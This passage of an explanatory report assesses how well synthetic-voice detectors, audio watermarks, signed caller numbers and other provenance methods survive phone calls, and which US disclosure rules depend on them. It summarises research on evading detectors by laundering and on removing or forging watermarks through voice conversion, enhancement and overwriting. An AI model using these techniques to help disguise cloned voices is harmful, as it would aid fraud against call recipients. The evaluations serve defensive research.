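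Zhang and colleagues' best detector labelled 68% of replayed human speech an attack under EchoFake's unfamiliar conditions. The test scores these labels as correct, but they would all be false alarms for a detector meant to find AI voices. ReplayFactor's 3.05% error rate is based on the same definition of an attack, so it does not measure how often the system would mistake a played voicemail for a synthetic voice.

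The definition can also make a detector look worse than it is. Detectors trained on older collections had equal error rates of 38% to 56% on EchoFake's unfamiliar conditions, but some of those errors were cases where the detector correctly classified a human voice as human.

Microsoft's training data may encourage the confusion too. Delgado and colleagues list about 26,000 synthetic clips played through loudspeakers, but no human speech played that way. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat the sound of a loudspeaker as evidence of AI. Including human speech played through loudspeakers would be a simple precaution.

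On a speakerphone call, the caller's live voice picks up echoes as it crosses the room to the microphone, but no loudspeaker has played it. Luong and colleagues added echo only to synthetic clips, and ReplayDF contains only played speech, so neither shows how often a detector would wrongly flag a person on speakerphone.

Other kinds of processing cause similar confusion. In *What Counts as Real?* (2026), Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues changed the voice quality of human and synthetic clips, for example by making them breathy or creaky. Their detector almost always recognised that a clip had been processed, but it labelled 683 of 2,000 processed human clips as synthetic and 229 of 2,000 processed synthetic clips as human. *Proteus* (2026), a small test of Resemble AI's commercial detector, likewise found it much easier to make human speech look synthetic than to make synthetic speech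 look human. ReplayDF showed the opposite pattern, so a bank would have to measure both kinds of error for its own detector.

Separate scores for "synthetic" and "played" would let an agent treat a voicemail differently from a suspected clone. In *Discriminate natural versus loudspeaker emitted speech*, Le, Gilberton and Duong (2019) studied only how to detect played speech, partly to stop voice assistants from responding to other devices. But a voicemail and a stolen recording are both human speech from a loudspeaker and may sound identical, so the agent has to know why the caller is playing a recording to tell them apart.

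## Can the signals be removed or faked on purpose?

Provenance signals can be removed or faked on purpose, at least in the laboratory. Researchers have made watermarks undetectable, disguised traces of synthesis, and added watermarks to real speech, often with little loss of sound quality. A fraudster using a cloned voice would want a bank's detectors to miss any watermark or traces of synthesis. A politician recorded saying something damaging might want a watermark added to the genuine recording so that it passes for a fake.

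### A blind test of laundered speech

Laundering means deliberately processing synthetic speech to make its origin harder to detect. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that measured how laundering affects detection. Teams submitted detectors without receiving the test clips or learning which generators had produced them. The organisers ran each detector offline and returned only accuracy scores, with source names hidden. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round. The human speech came from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls and shortwave radio, and the synthetic speech came from 13 generators.

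The three tasks used raw, processed and laundered synthetic speech. The table gives the results of the best team, from the Politecnico di Milano. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of human clips that the detector accepts as human, so guessing scores 50%.

| Synthetic clips | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 79% | 5% | 87% |
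| Processed, mostly by compression or resampling | 67% | 7% | 80% |
| Laundered with background noise, echo or loudspeaker playback | 39% | 8% | 66% |

When the organisers combined all three kinds of laundering, the team's balanced accuracy fell to 58%. Another team detected 81% of the laundered clips, but it also flagged 79% of the human ones. Ordinary processing could also reduce accuracy. On clips that imitated phone audio, the Milan team's balanced accuracy was 71%, well below its average for processed speech.

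If the bank with 9,900 human callers and 100 synthetic ones used the Milan detector, and every synthetic caller had laundered the voice, the detector would flag 39 synthetic calls and about 790 human ones. Only about 5% of the flagged calls would be synthetic.

The organisers chose the kinds of laundering that most damaged their own benchmark detectors, so a typical fraudster might evade detection less often. However, they altered only the synthetic clips, so the test doesn't show how often the detectors would flag human callers in cars or echoing rooms as synthetic.

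The competition also gave teams feedback on their submissions, which a bank doesn't get because fraudsters don't tell it which calls its detector missed. The Milan team scored 52% on its first submission and reached 87% by using the feedback from later ones. No team scored above 65% on its first submission.

### Training on laundered speech

The obvious remedy is to add laundered speech to a detector's training data. In *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024) trained AASIST on speech with added noise, echo, compression, resampling and filtering. They then entered it in ASVspoof 5, a later round of the detection challenge described earlier.

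MP3 compression, which was part of the detector's training, raised its equal error rate only slightly, from 16.9% on uncompressed clips to 18.0%. The error rate was 29% to 32% on speech at 8,000 samples a second, even though the training included some speech resampled to that rate. It was about 27% after a neural codec, which the training did not cover.

The most harmful disturbances were small changes to the sound that an attacker calculates to mislead a detector. For one synthetic voice, one kind of these changes raised the error rate from 14.9% to 30.2%, and two kinds together raised it to 41.2%.

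The experiment didn't include a detector trained without laundered speech, so we can't tell how much the extra training helped. There is better evidence that retraining helps with echo, because retraining with simulated rooms reduced errors in the replay tests by Müller and colleagues.

More varied training data does not necessarily help with laundering. In *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Ali, Subramani and colleagues (2025) expanded the training data for their SAFE entry to cover nine languages and more than 70 speech generators, changed the pretrained model and lengthened the clips. Balanced accuracy rose from 53% to 81% on raw speech and from 59% to 82% on processed speech, but stayed at about 50% on laundered speech. A version with another pretrained model reached 62% on laundered speech, but only 64% on raw and 54% on processed speech.

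### Passing marked speech through another voice model

An attacker can try to remove a watermark by using a second speech model to produce the words again. Wen and colleagues ran speech with seven watermarks through five voice-conversion models. Bit accuracy fell to about 50% for all seven, the same as guessing.

Conversion reduced sound quality. The average PESQ score fell from 4.17 to between 1.07 and 2.33, depending on the model. But PESQ compares the result with the original recording, so a newly generated wave scores lower even if it sounds natural. On another computed measure, ViSQOL, the best conversion scored 4.04 out of 5, down from 4.87. A bank clerk listening over a narrowband line might not notice the difference.

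Conversion may also leave evidence, because the second model is itself a speech generator. Some results from the SAFE challenge support this. The Milan team's balanced accuracy was 87% on raw speech, but 92% and 95% after two of the four neural codecs. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that these two codecs' decoders resemble those in speech generators. Accuracy was only 83% and 78% after the other two codecs, so a bank can't count on this effect. But an attacker who removes a watermark this way may not have hidden that the speech is synthetic, which is a good reason to run both kinds of detector.

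### When a real voice carries a borrowed watermark

An attacker who wants to discredit real speech needs to add a watermark to it instead. In *Limitations of Watermarking AI-Generated Speech using AudioSeal*, Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) tested both adding and hiding AudioSeal's watermark. They used human recordings throughout, even in place of synthetic speech, which is reasonable for testing a watermark.

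The attack meant to hide the watermark applied an ordinary speech-enhancement method. The attack meant to fake it added watermarks made for one speaker to recordings of another. The table shows how many clips scored above AudioSeal's default threshold of 0.5.

| Clips | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Watermarked speech | 100% |
| Watermarked speech after enhancement | 38% |
| Real speech | 0% |
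| Real speech with a borrowed watermark | 22% |
| The same, when the attacker could check scores with the detector | 60% |

Enhancement hardly changed the sound, with an average PESQ score of 3.98. The borrowed watermarks cost more, with a score of about 3.4.

The watermark survived enhancement. When Faziludeen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.147, the detector again separated all the enhanced clips from ordinary real speech without error. If hiding were the only threat, a lower threshold would solve the problem, as long as the bank knew to use it.

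A threshold of 0.147 doesn't solve the problem, because it would also flag much of the real speech with a borrowed watermark, which scored about 0.4 on average. The scores for hidden and borrowed watermarks overlap, so no single threshold can detect all the hidden ones and reject all the borrowed ones.

The overlap makes the detector's result weak grounds for accusing someone of using AI or for clearing a recording that someone says is fake. Suppose a recording is equally likely to be synthetic speech with a hidden watermark or real speech with a borrowed one. At the default threshold, a positive result raises the chance that it is synthetic from 50% to only 63%, and a negative result lowers it to 44%. If the forger had access to the detector, a positive result lowers the chance to 39%.

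Average error rates look much better because most recordings are not in dispute. Faziludeen and colleagues imagined a social network where 94% of clips were ordinary speech, and where watermarked, enhanced and borrowed-watermark clips made up 2% each. The equal error rate was only 1.6%. But ordinary speech scores close to zero, so nearly all the false alarms must have come from the real recordings with borrowed watermarks, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about three quarters of them. So a detector with an error rate that seems tolerable for the whole network would give very poor protection to someone targeted by a forger.

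The study covers one watermark and clips a few seconds long, and it does not include a telephone line. A telephone line would probably weaken both genuine and borrowed watermarks, but nobody seems to have measured whether it would weaken them equally.

### Replacing one company's watermark with another's

A forger can also change whom a watermark identifies. In *Yours or Mine?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a second watermark to speech that already had one from AudioSeal, Timbre or WavMark. When both watermarks came from the same system, the original message was no longer fully readable in at least 99.8% of clips, and the detector read the new message perfectly. Keeping the software secret offered little protection, because imitations that the team trained without the original's internal values or training data still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

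Overwriting a watermark is a poor way to hide that speech is synthetic, because the clip still contains a readable watermark. But if the watermark's message identifies the company or account that generated a fraudulent call, a forger could overwrite it to shift the blame to someone else.

When a recording carried watermarks from two different systems, both mostly remained readable. Such a recording could point to two sources, and no one could tell from the detectors alone which watermark came first.

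Adding or removing a watermark can also mislead synthetic-speech detectors. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) confirms Resemble AI's warning that a detector can learn to recognise the watermark instead of signs of synthesis. Removing the watermark made such a detector accept fake speech as human, and adding it made the detector reject a real voice. A detector trained on speech without watermarks resisted both attacks and also worked better on unfamiliar speech.

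### Does removal take skill, or ruin the sound?

Attackers can sometimes remove a watermark with little loss of speech quality. Voice conversion can make the speech sound worse, but the Cork team's enhancement method barely affected quality and required no knowledge of AudioSeal. Wen and colleagues also found that changing the pitch reduced bit accuracy to below 60% for every watermark they tested, while the ViSQOL quality score stayed above 4. Some attackers would not need to remove the watermark deliberately, because routine noise suppression or playing a voice through a loudspeaker can hide it by accident.

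A more persuasive defence is that many people who misuse speech generators never change the default settings. In January 2024, about 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a call in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Ali, Subramani and Malik, the security company Pindrop concluded that the voice probably came from ElevenLabs, a mainstream commercial service. A watermark could have made that attribution more certain, but ElevenLabs did not begin adding watermarks until 2026.

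More speech generators now make detection easier by default. *The Watermark Shortcut* notes that Chatterbox, Resemble AI's open-source speech generator, adds the Perth watermark to every clip. Someone who runs their own copy could remove that step, but a careless user would not. How much this helps depends on what share of fraudsters are careless, which nobody seems to have measured. That share could also shrink once criminals learn about the watermark.

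### What a secret key protects

Traditional watermarks often use a secret key, so that only someone with the key can read or forge them. Yao and colleagues point out that learned watermarks usually have no key. *KeyBound* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds one to a learned watermark. It scrambles a 16-bit message with the key and makes the added sound depend on the speech around it, so that sound doesn't fit another recording.

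Anyone can check whether a KeyBound watermark is present, but only someone with the key can confirm whose it is. The system accepts an attribution if at least 14 of the 16 bits match, which happens by chance at most about 0.2% of the time with the wrong key. In tests, it rejected watermarks that Zhu and colleagues had moved to unrelated recordings, the kind of forgery that AudioSeal accepted as genuine.

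This improvement has limits. A 0.2% error rate is low for one company's key, but if a bank checked a call against 100 companies' keys, the chance of at least one accidental match could be as high as 19%. The calculation also assumes that the forger has only one recording. Zhu and colleagues offer no guarantee if the forger collects many recordings with the same key or already knows the message.

The key also protects the company better than it protects a speaker whose real recording someone wants to discredit. Zhu and colleagues assume that the watermarking software may be public, so a forger could run it on a real recording with a made-up key. The company could use its own key to show that the watermark wasn't its own, but the public check would still detect a watermark. A bank or newspaper that relied only on the public check could therefore mistake the recording for AI speech.

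A key also does not prevent removal. KeyBound's detector still found every watermark after a noise-removal process that defeated AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training and to the watermark's link with the surrounding speech. After unfamiliar neural processing, the detector often still found the watermark but had more trouble reading the exact message. The bank might then learn that a voice was synthetic but not who generated it.

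### Watermarks in the content of speech

Semantic watermarks try to make removal harder by changing broad features of speech, such as its sounds, rhythm and tone, instead of adding a faint pattern to the sound wave. *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) converts speech into a series of numbers that describe these features, shifts all the numbers slightly in a direction that represents the message, and generates a new wave from the result. This leaves no separate layer of sound for an attacker to remove.

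The table shows detection rates on 100 marked clips of read English speech. The first two rows show deliberate attacks. One searches for a damaging change to each clip, and the other trains a network to remove watermarks.

| Processing | LambdaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based removal | 91% | 23% | 4% |
| Learned removal | 97% | 0% | 29% |
| Conventional codecs | 75% | 2% | 25% |
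| EnCodec | 70% | 13% | 0% |

LambdaMark withstood both attacks much better than the others, but the comparison may understate AudioSeal's performance. AudioSeal's bit accuracy was only 52% on untouched clips, far below what other teams have found, and its 2% detection rate after conventional codecs conflicts with the perfect scores reported earlier for MP3 and Opus at moderate bitrates. The bitrates or the way the team ran AudioSeal may explain the difference.

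LambdaMark's waveform is less faithful to the original than AudioSeal's, with a ViSQOL score of 4.44 compared with 4.94. Speech-recognition transcripts also changed slightly more with LambdaMark. However, a measure that judges naturalness without the original rated LambdaMark slightly higher.

*SSTMark* (2026) describes another semantic watermark, which uses speech-to-text and text-to-speech models, and reports strong average robustness on AudioMarkBench. A watermark can have a high average and still fail completely against one kind of processing, which would be enough for an attacker to remove it.

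Li and colleagues mainly tested removal, and they did not try converting a marked clip into another voice, which defeated all seven watermarks in the survey. Forgery is also a concern, because LambdaMark uses the same direction for every recording with the same message. The codec results matter at least as much for telephone use, because LambdaMark lost more clips to ordinary compression than to either deliberate attack. After EnCodec, its bit accuracy was 54%, so the detector could often tell that speech had a watermark but not what the message was.

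## What still works from one end of a call to the other?

Information about a voice is more likely to survive a phone call if it doesn't depend on faint details of the sound. The network can carry it beside the audio, or two phones can exchange it slowly, with enough extra bits to correct errors. A company can also check the voice before it enters the phone network, or the caller can say that it is artificial. Most of these approaches need the caller's cooperation, and some establish who is calling without showing whether the voice is synthetic.

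### What a signed caller number vouches for

A caller can make someone else's number appear on the recipient's screen. US telephone companies try to prevent this with technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, explains how the standards work. When the clinic's automated system calls a patient, the clinic's telephone company adds a short record to the message that sets up the call. The record contains the calling number, the company's name and a rating of how much the company knows about the caller. The company signs the record, and the patient's telephone company uses a public key to check the signature.

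The rating is A, B or C. An A means the company put the call onto the internet-based telephone network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer is associated with the number. A B means the company can identify the customer but hasn't verified the number. A C covers the remaining cases, such as calls a US company receives from a foreign network.

Nothing in the record describes the voice, so even a fraudster would get an A when calling from a number properly registered to them.

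An A rating doesn't guarantee that the number a call displays is genuine. According to the FCC, Lingo Telecom gave A ratings to 3,978 of the calls that imitated President Biden's voice, although the calls displayed a false number. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B rating.

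The ratings still give some information about whether a call is a robocall. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) classifies 1.6% of calls rated A as robocalls, about half the 3.2% rate for all calls, and 7.8% of those rated C. This difference can help a telephone company decide which calls to block, but an A rating is weak reassurance for the person answering.

### Where the signature gets lost

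STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. Older networks set up calls with messages that normally have no place for its signed record, so a single old link on the route can remove it.

In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls TransNexus measured arrived with a signature, and 33.8% arrived with an A attestation. The signed share was the highest the company had recorded, up from 38% in September 2025. TNS (2025) reports a signed share of 84% for calls between seven large US providers in the first half of 2025. Both companies sell robocall protection, and they measured different traffic. A call between two large carriers will probably keep its signature, but one that passes through smaller networks may not.

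The debt-collection trade group ACA International and others told the FCC that scammers deliberately route calls over old links to remove signatures. In May 2026, the agency proposed to ban such routing when a provider has a choice. It also proposed that companies in the middle of a route sign any unsigned calls they receive from older networks. That would do more to increase the number of signed calls than to identify callers, because a company in the middle has no relationship with the caller and can only give a C-level attestation.

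Another proposal would preserve the original record. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that providers keeping their older networks would have to adopt a standard way to authenticate calls across them. One candidate method sends the authentication information over the old link itself.

A telephone company could in principle add a signed statement that its customer uses a synthetic voice. Codecs would not damage the statement, but the company would usually have to take the customer's word for it, as Lingo did with the numbers. Calls from abroad are another gap because, as *CallShield* points out, the US certificate system does not extend globally.

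### Why signed files stop at the phone

Speech generators that support C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, can attach a signed record called a manifest to each sound file. The manifest states that AI made the speech and contains a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. If someone changes the sound, the hash no longer matches.

When the clinic plays a recorded reminder into an ordinary call, its telephone software reads the samples from the file and passes them to the codec. The file and its manifest stay on the clinic's computer.

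Sending the manifest by another route wouldn't help, because the codec changes the samples and the patient's phone would compute a different hash even if nobody had tampered with the message. C2PA also allows a watermark in the sound to point to a manifest stored online, but that watermark has to survive the call. *Ultrasound Watermark* similarly classifies provenance schemes run by media platforms as not working during a call.

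Signed files are better suited to voice messages, as long as the app delivers the original file with its manifest. If the app compresses the message again, it has to sign a new manifest that records the change.

### Two phones with a shared secret

*CallShield* identifies the caller's device by exchanging data through watermarks in both people's speech, and needs no help from the telephone companies. A customer and a bank would first agree on a secret key outside the call, for example when the customer registers. During a call, their devices would use the watermarks to check that the caller has the key.

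The caller's phone starts by sending a short signal that it wants to authenticate. The other phone replies with a challenge made of a random 64-bit number N and a 64-bit label S for the call. The caller's phone combines these with the secret key K to compute

response = first 128 bits of HMAC(K, N followed by S)

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The other phone performs the same calculation and, if the results match, sends a final signal to confirm. A recording of an earlier call is useless to a fraudster because the next call has a different challenge.

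The watermark carries one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. At 8,000 samples a second, each bit spans 320 samples. Each message starts with a fixed 15-bit pattern that shows the receiver where to begin, and error correction makes the rest of the message much longer. The times below follow from these figures.

| Message | Sent by | Bits before error correction | Bits sent, including the 15-bit pattern | Speech needed |
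|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | caller | 8 | 46 | 1.8 seconds |
| Challenge | person called | 128 | 526 | 21.0 seconds |
| Response | caller | 128 | 526 | 21.0 seconds |
| Confirmation | person called | a short signal | 46 | 1.8 seconds |

The messages alone take about 46 seconds. With added delays, the reported time is 54.8 seconds if everything works on the first attempt and about 63 seconds on average with retries. The longest run took 106 seconds.

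A minute is a long time in a fraud call, and the person called has to supply nearly 23 seconds of the speech. Many failures occurred during silence, long low-pitched vowels or steady background tones, which do little to mask the watermark. A customer who mostly listens would be a difficult case.

### Why 92% of bits gives only 67% of messages

At its default strength, the watermark delivers 92% of bits correctly on clean speech, but only 67% of 16-bit messages arrive with every bit correct.

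If errors were independent, the chance that all 16 bits are right would be only about 26% (0.92 multiplied by itself 16 times). The reported figure is higher, which implies that errors cluster. On average, 1.28 of every 16 bits are wrong, but the errors all fall in the 33% of messages that fail, so a failed message has about four wrong bits on average. This fits the finding that certain kinds of sound cause most of the errors.

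The 67% is also a rough estimate. All the recovery rates in *CallShield* are consistent with multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each condition was tested with about 40 messages. Bit accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether messages get through. With pink noise added to a fifth of the speech, about 92% of bits were still correct, but only 38% of messages were recovered perfectly.

Error correction makes the longer messages possible. The 128-bit challenge is encoded as 511 bits, and the receiver can recover it if no more than 55 of them are wrong. At 92% accuracy, about 41 bits are wrong on average, which is within the limit. White noise on a fifth of the speech lowers accuracy to 88%, or about 61 wrong bits, so the receiver would usually fail to recover the challenge.

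The system then repeats the failed message with a stronger watermark. By the third attempt under the same noise, 92.5% of bits are correct and about 38 are wrong, so the message should usually get through. On clean speech, the whole exchange succeeded 86% of the time on the first attempt, 91% by the second and 99.2% by the third. With a low-pass filter on a fifth of the speech, success rose from 70% on the first attempt to 98% by the third.

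### No codec and no carrier

These results come from a simulation. *CallShield* used speech from Switchboard, about 260 hours of recorded telephone conversations, then added noise, echo, filtering, volume changes and delays of up to 120 milliseconds. It did not send the watermarked speech through AMR, EVS, G.711 or Opus, or through a carrier's network. *CallShield* says it covers compression, but the only compression among its listed distortions is a reduction in volume.

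The distortions also covered only part of each message. In the tests with retries, they affected 20% of the speech, whereas a codec or telephone filter affects all of it. When a band-pass filter covered 80% of the speech, accuracy was 83.5% at the default strength and 88.4% at the strength used on the third attempt. Even 88.4% accuracy leaves about 59 wrong bits in a challenge, slightly too many to correct. The study describes such filtering as unusually severe because mobile codecs keep the middle frequencies. But AMR can keep those frequencies and still replace the fine details of the wave that contain the watermark.

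If the system worked on real calls, passing its check would be strong evidence that the calling device had the key, since no attacker without the key passed in the tests. The voice could still be synthetic, because the clinic's automated caller could hold a key as easily as a receptionist's phone. The check also happens only once, so it doesn't cover what a different speaker says on the same phone later.

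### A watermark for live human speech

*Ultrasound Watermark* describes a method intended to show that a person is speaking at that moment. During a call, the caller's phone plays six faint tones between 20,000 and 21,500 Hz, too high for most people to hear. The tones bounce off the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks, and the phone's microphone records the reflections. A neural network turns the movements into a watermark in the ordinary speech range and adds it to the speech. The phone doesn't send the ultrasound over the call.

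The receiving phone checks for a watermark that matches the speech. A played recording should fail this check because it has no matching mouth movements. Both people need the app, and a human caller without it would also fail.

The training and test data came from 22 people reading ten sentences typical of phone scams, such as a warning that an account will be suspended. They used eight phones in four kinds of surroundings. Without a codec, the detector found 93% of genuine watermarks and wrongly accepted 1% of other samples. The results below come from a separate codec test, which used a different threshold.

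| Codec | Genuine speech accepted | Other speech wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 19% |
| G.711, 64 kbit/s | 98% | 19% |
| Opus, 96 kbit/s | 97% | 20% |
| G.722, 64 kbit/s | 45% | 6% |
| Opus, 48 kbit/s | 8% | 50% |
| Opus, 16 kbit/s | 7% | 45% |
| Speex, 16 kbit/s | 6% | 1% |

The 98% for G.711 comes with a 19% false acceptance rate, which makes it less impressive. With Opus at 48 kbit/s, the detector does worse than chance, accepting half of the other speech but only 8% of the genuine speech. A bank that relied on it for such calls would reject most real customers and accept half of the impostors.

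Even the G.711 result may not apply to an ordinary telephone line. A narrowband line filters out most sound below about 300 Hz, and the G.711 test seems to have used the codec without that filter. The detector evidently relies heavily on low frequencies. In a separate test, removing everything below 300 Hz and above 8,000 Hz cut detection from 93% to 29%, and removing everything below 500 Hz cut it to 2%.

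### Imitating the mouth as well as the voice

*Ultrasound Watermark* accepted at most 1% of attacks that used only a voice, or a voice with unrelated mouth movements. When the movements matched the words, it accepted 37% of replayed speech and 30% of synthetic speech.

In this test, the researchers paired each fake voice with ultrasound from a different person saying the same sentence and lined up the starting points, so no one imitated the speech live. A live attacker might have more trouble keeping in time with a recording, or might do better after practice. An attacker who obtained speech that already had the target's watermark, and marked it again with matching movements, succeeded 46% of the time.

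Live voice conversion is a more natural attack, because the fraudster is speaking and the phone senses real movements. The study argues that conversion delays the voice enough that it no longer matches those movements. The fastest converter timed in the study took 36 milliseconds. This defence could weaken as converters get faster, unless the detector becomes sensitive to smaller mismatches.

The system did have one clear advantage over ordinary audio-only detectors. When the attacker replaced only half of a two-second sentence with synthetic speech, the system accepted 26% of the altered sentences, while three audio-only detectors accepted 91% to 100%.

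The researchers also tested the system on live calls. Five people used it over eight days, holding their phones in different positions, and it recognised the watermark every day. These were internet calls between two copies of the researchers' app, so they did not pass through a telephone carrier.

### Checking the voice before it enters the line

A company that generates speech for customers online can identify its own output without detecting a provenance signal in the audio. It can log the text it receives, the account that sent it, the time, and the finished audio. If a bank provides a recording of a suspicious call, the company can transcribe it and search the log for the same words. A bad line matters little if the transcript is reasonably accurate.

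The log would be stronger evidence than a detector's score. Pindrop could conclude only that the Biden imitation probably came from ElevenLabs. A matching log entry could have confirmed that and identified the account.

The words alone are enough to identify a long, unusual message, but thousands of customers might generate "Your appointment has moved to Thursday." The company could then compare the call with its stored audio, using large-scale features such as how long each word lasts, the pauses and the changes in pitch. A codec preserves these features well enough for people to follow the conversation.

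The difficulty is that more comparisons produce more false matches. Suppose the company generates 100 million clips a day and a comparison produces a false match once in a million. Checking a recording against the whole day's output would give about 100 false matches. If the voice was generated live, the company would need to check only the clips from the few seconds before the patient heard it. A ten-second window contains about 11,600 clips, so about one search in 86 would produce a false match. If the fraudster generated the speech in advance, this narrower search would miss it.

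Logs have other limits. Someone who runs a generator on their own computer leaves no record with a company, and a live voice converter has no text to search for. Keeping every clip also means storing a lot of private speech, including a clinic's messages to patients. A bank may not know which company to ask. Even if it does, the answer would usually arrive after the call has ended, so logs are better for investigating fraud than for interrupting it.

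The calling platform, the company that connects a customer's software to the telephone network, receives injected speech before any telephone codec has compressed it, so a watermark detector can work there under almost ideal conditions. If the platform also generates the voice, it doesn't need a detector.

Another advantage for a platform that mostly serves automated callers is that a larger share of the calls it flags will be synthetic. Suppose half of its 1,000 calls are synthetic and its detector is as accurate as Microsoft's was on injected speech. The detector would flag 441 synthetic calls and five human ones, so 99% of the flagged calls would be synthetic. With the same error rates, only 8% of flagged calls were synthetic at the bank where one call in 1,000 was synthetic.

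The platform still has to tell the person being called the result of the check. It could play an announcement or add the result to the signed set-up message, but an old link in the call's path may remove that message. Fraudsters can avoid the check by using a different platform or by playing the voice into an ordinary phone.

### Saying that the voice is artificial

A spoken disclosure is the most robust signal because telephone systems are built to carry speech. The clinic's caller could begin with "This is an automated voice calling from your clinic." The patient needs no app, key or detector to understand it, and it survives codecs, transcoding and loudspeakers wherever the rest of the call is intelligible.

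A spoken disclosure that the voice is AI-generated is robust because it doesn't have to be hidden, as a watermark does. Even if the network loses 5% of the packets, the listener will usually still understand the disclosure.

Timing matters more than sound quality, because someone who joins late, or whose voicemail starts recording halfway through the greeting, may miss the statement. The caller can repeat it after a transfer or when someone asks. A bank could use speech recognition to find such statements, although it would have to allow for different languages and wording.

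Spoken disclosure works well for honest automated callers, especially together with a signed number, but it does almost nothing to expose dishonest ones. A fraudster imitating a customer won't announce that the voice is synthetic, and the bank can't infer anything from silence, because human callers don't normally say whether their voice is real either.

### What each approach needs from the people on the call

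The table includes watermarks and synthetic-speech detectors for comparison. Only the detectors can work without help from the caller, the company that generated the voice, or the company that connected the call.

| Approach | What a positive result supports | Who must cooperate | What breaks it | Tested on real calls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed caller number | A telephone company vouches for the number, if the rating is A | The caller's telephone company and every network on the route | Old links, careless or dishonest ratings | Yes, in daily use |
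| Signed file (C2PA) | The signer made a statement about how the file was produced | The file's maker and every service that handles it | Any ordinary call | No, the record doesn't enter the call |
| Watermark in synthetic speech | A particular generator made the speech | The generator's maker, and whoever runs the detector | Low-bitrate and neural codecs, re-recording, deliberate removal or forgery | Apparently not on mobile networks |
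| Synthetic-speech detector | The voice sounds synthetic | Only the receiving side | Unfamiliar codecs, loudspeaker playback, laundering | Yes, with limited public results |
| *CallShield* | The calling device has a shared key | Both people, before and during the call | Too many wrong bits, too little speech; codecs untested | No, simulated distortions only |
| *Ultrasound Watermark* | A mouth near the phone moved in time with the speech | Both people, using the same app | Low-bitrate codecs, loss of low frequencies, matched mouth movements | On internet calls between apps, not through a carrier |
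| Generator's log or stored audio | A company generated those words or that clip | The generator's operator, and someone with a recording | Locally run generators, deleted logs, common phrases | Unclear |
| Check at the calling platform | The voice was synthetic before it entered the line | The platform | Another platform, or a loudspeaker and an ordinary phone | Unclear |
| Spoken disclosure | The caller states that the voice is artificial | The caller | Silence, lying, a listener who joins late | Needs only a call clear enough to understand |

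## Which disclosure rules depend on detecting the voice?

Very few rules on artificial voices in phone calls require anyone to detect one. A clinic that uses a speech generator to call patients knows the voice is artificial, so it can get their consent or announce the voice without analysing any audio. Detection matters when an investigator has to prove that a caller used a synthetic voice without disclosing it, or when a law requires the developer of a generator to put a detectable mark in its output. The EU, California and China have such laws, but none of them sets a test for telephone calls.

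### US law requires consent, not an announcement

The main US rule is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither term. In February 2024, the FCC's unanimous ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, confirmed that the restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". The ruling is still in force.

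The clinic therefore needs a patient's consent before its system calls their mobile, unless the call is for an emergency or is exempt. Advertising calls need written consent. The message must begin by naming whoever is responsible for the call, and a sales message must also offer a way to stop further calls. "This is your clinic. Your appointment has moved to Thursday" would satisfy the naming rule. The ruling does not require the message to disclose that the voice is artificial.

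The FCC argues that asking for consent also makes people more wary. But a consent request is a weak form of disclosure, because a patient may have agreed to automated calls years before the clinic started using AI.

The ruling depends on detection more for some kinds of call than for others. The Act treats recorded and artificial voices alike, so if a company plays one message to 10,000 mobiles without consent, an investigator can prove the breach without knowing whether the voice was human or generated. A breach is harder to prove in a live conversation, where the origin of the voice can decide whether the call was legal. Without consent, a person can generally dial a mobile by hand and talk about anything except a sale, but an AI system needs consent to hold the same conversation.

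Live voice conversion is hard to classify under the ruling. The ruling calls AI voices artificial "because a person is not speaking them", but a fraudster using a voice converter is speaking. It also treats voice cloning as artificial because it "artificially simulates a human voice", which probably covers conversion too. A company that used a converter to soften its agents' accents could argue more plausibly that the ruling doesn't apply.

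The FCC's ruling describes the Act as covering calls made with either an autodialer, a machine that dials numbers automatically, or an artificial voice. A fraudster who dials one grandmother's mobile by hand and plays her grandson's cloned voice therefore needs her consent. *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, instead says that a scam call in a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses an autodialer. The ruling is the better authority because it interprets the Act directly.

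The Act protects home lines, mobiles and a few special lines such as emergency numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service, it protects businesses mainly when automated calls reach their mobiles. A call to a bank's switchboard in a cloned voice, as Microsoft simulated, is therefore largely outside the consent rule, although fraud laws still apply. A toll-free number may be different, because the Act also covers lines where the person called pays for the call. The Act doesn't cover AI systems that answer calls, so the clinic can use one to answer the phone without telling patients.

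### The proposal to make callers say so

The FCC proposed a disclosure rule in August 2024 and published it that September under the same title as the ruling. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would require callers using an AI-generated voice to "clearly disclose" at the start of each call that it uses AI. When asking for consent, they would also have to tell people that the consent may cover AI-generated calls.

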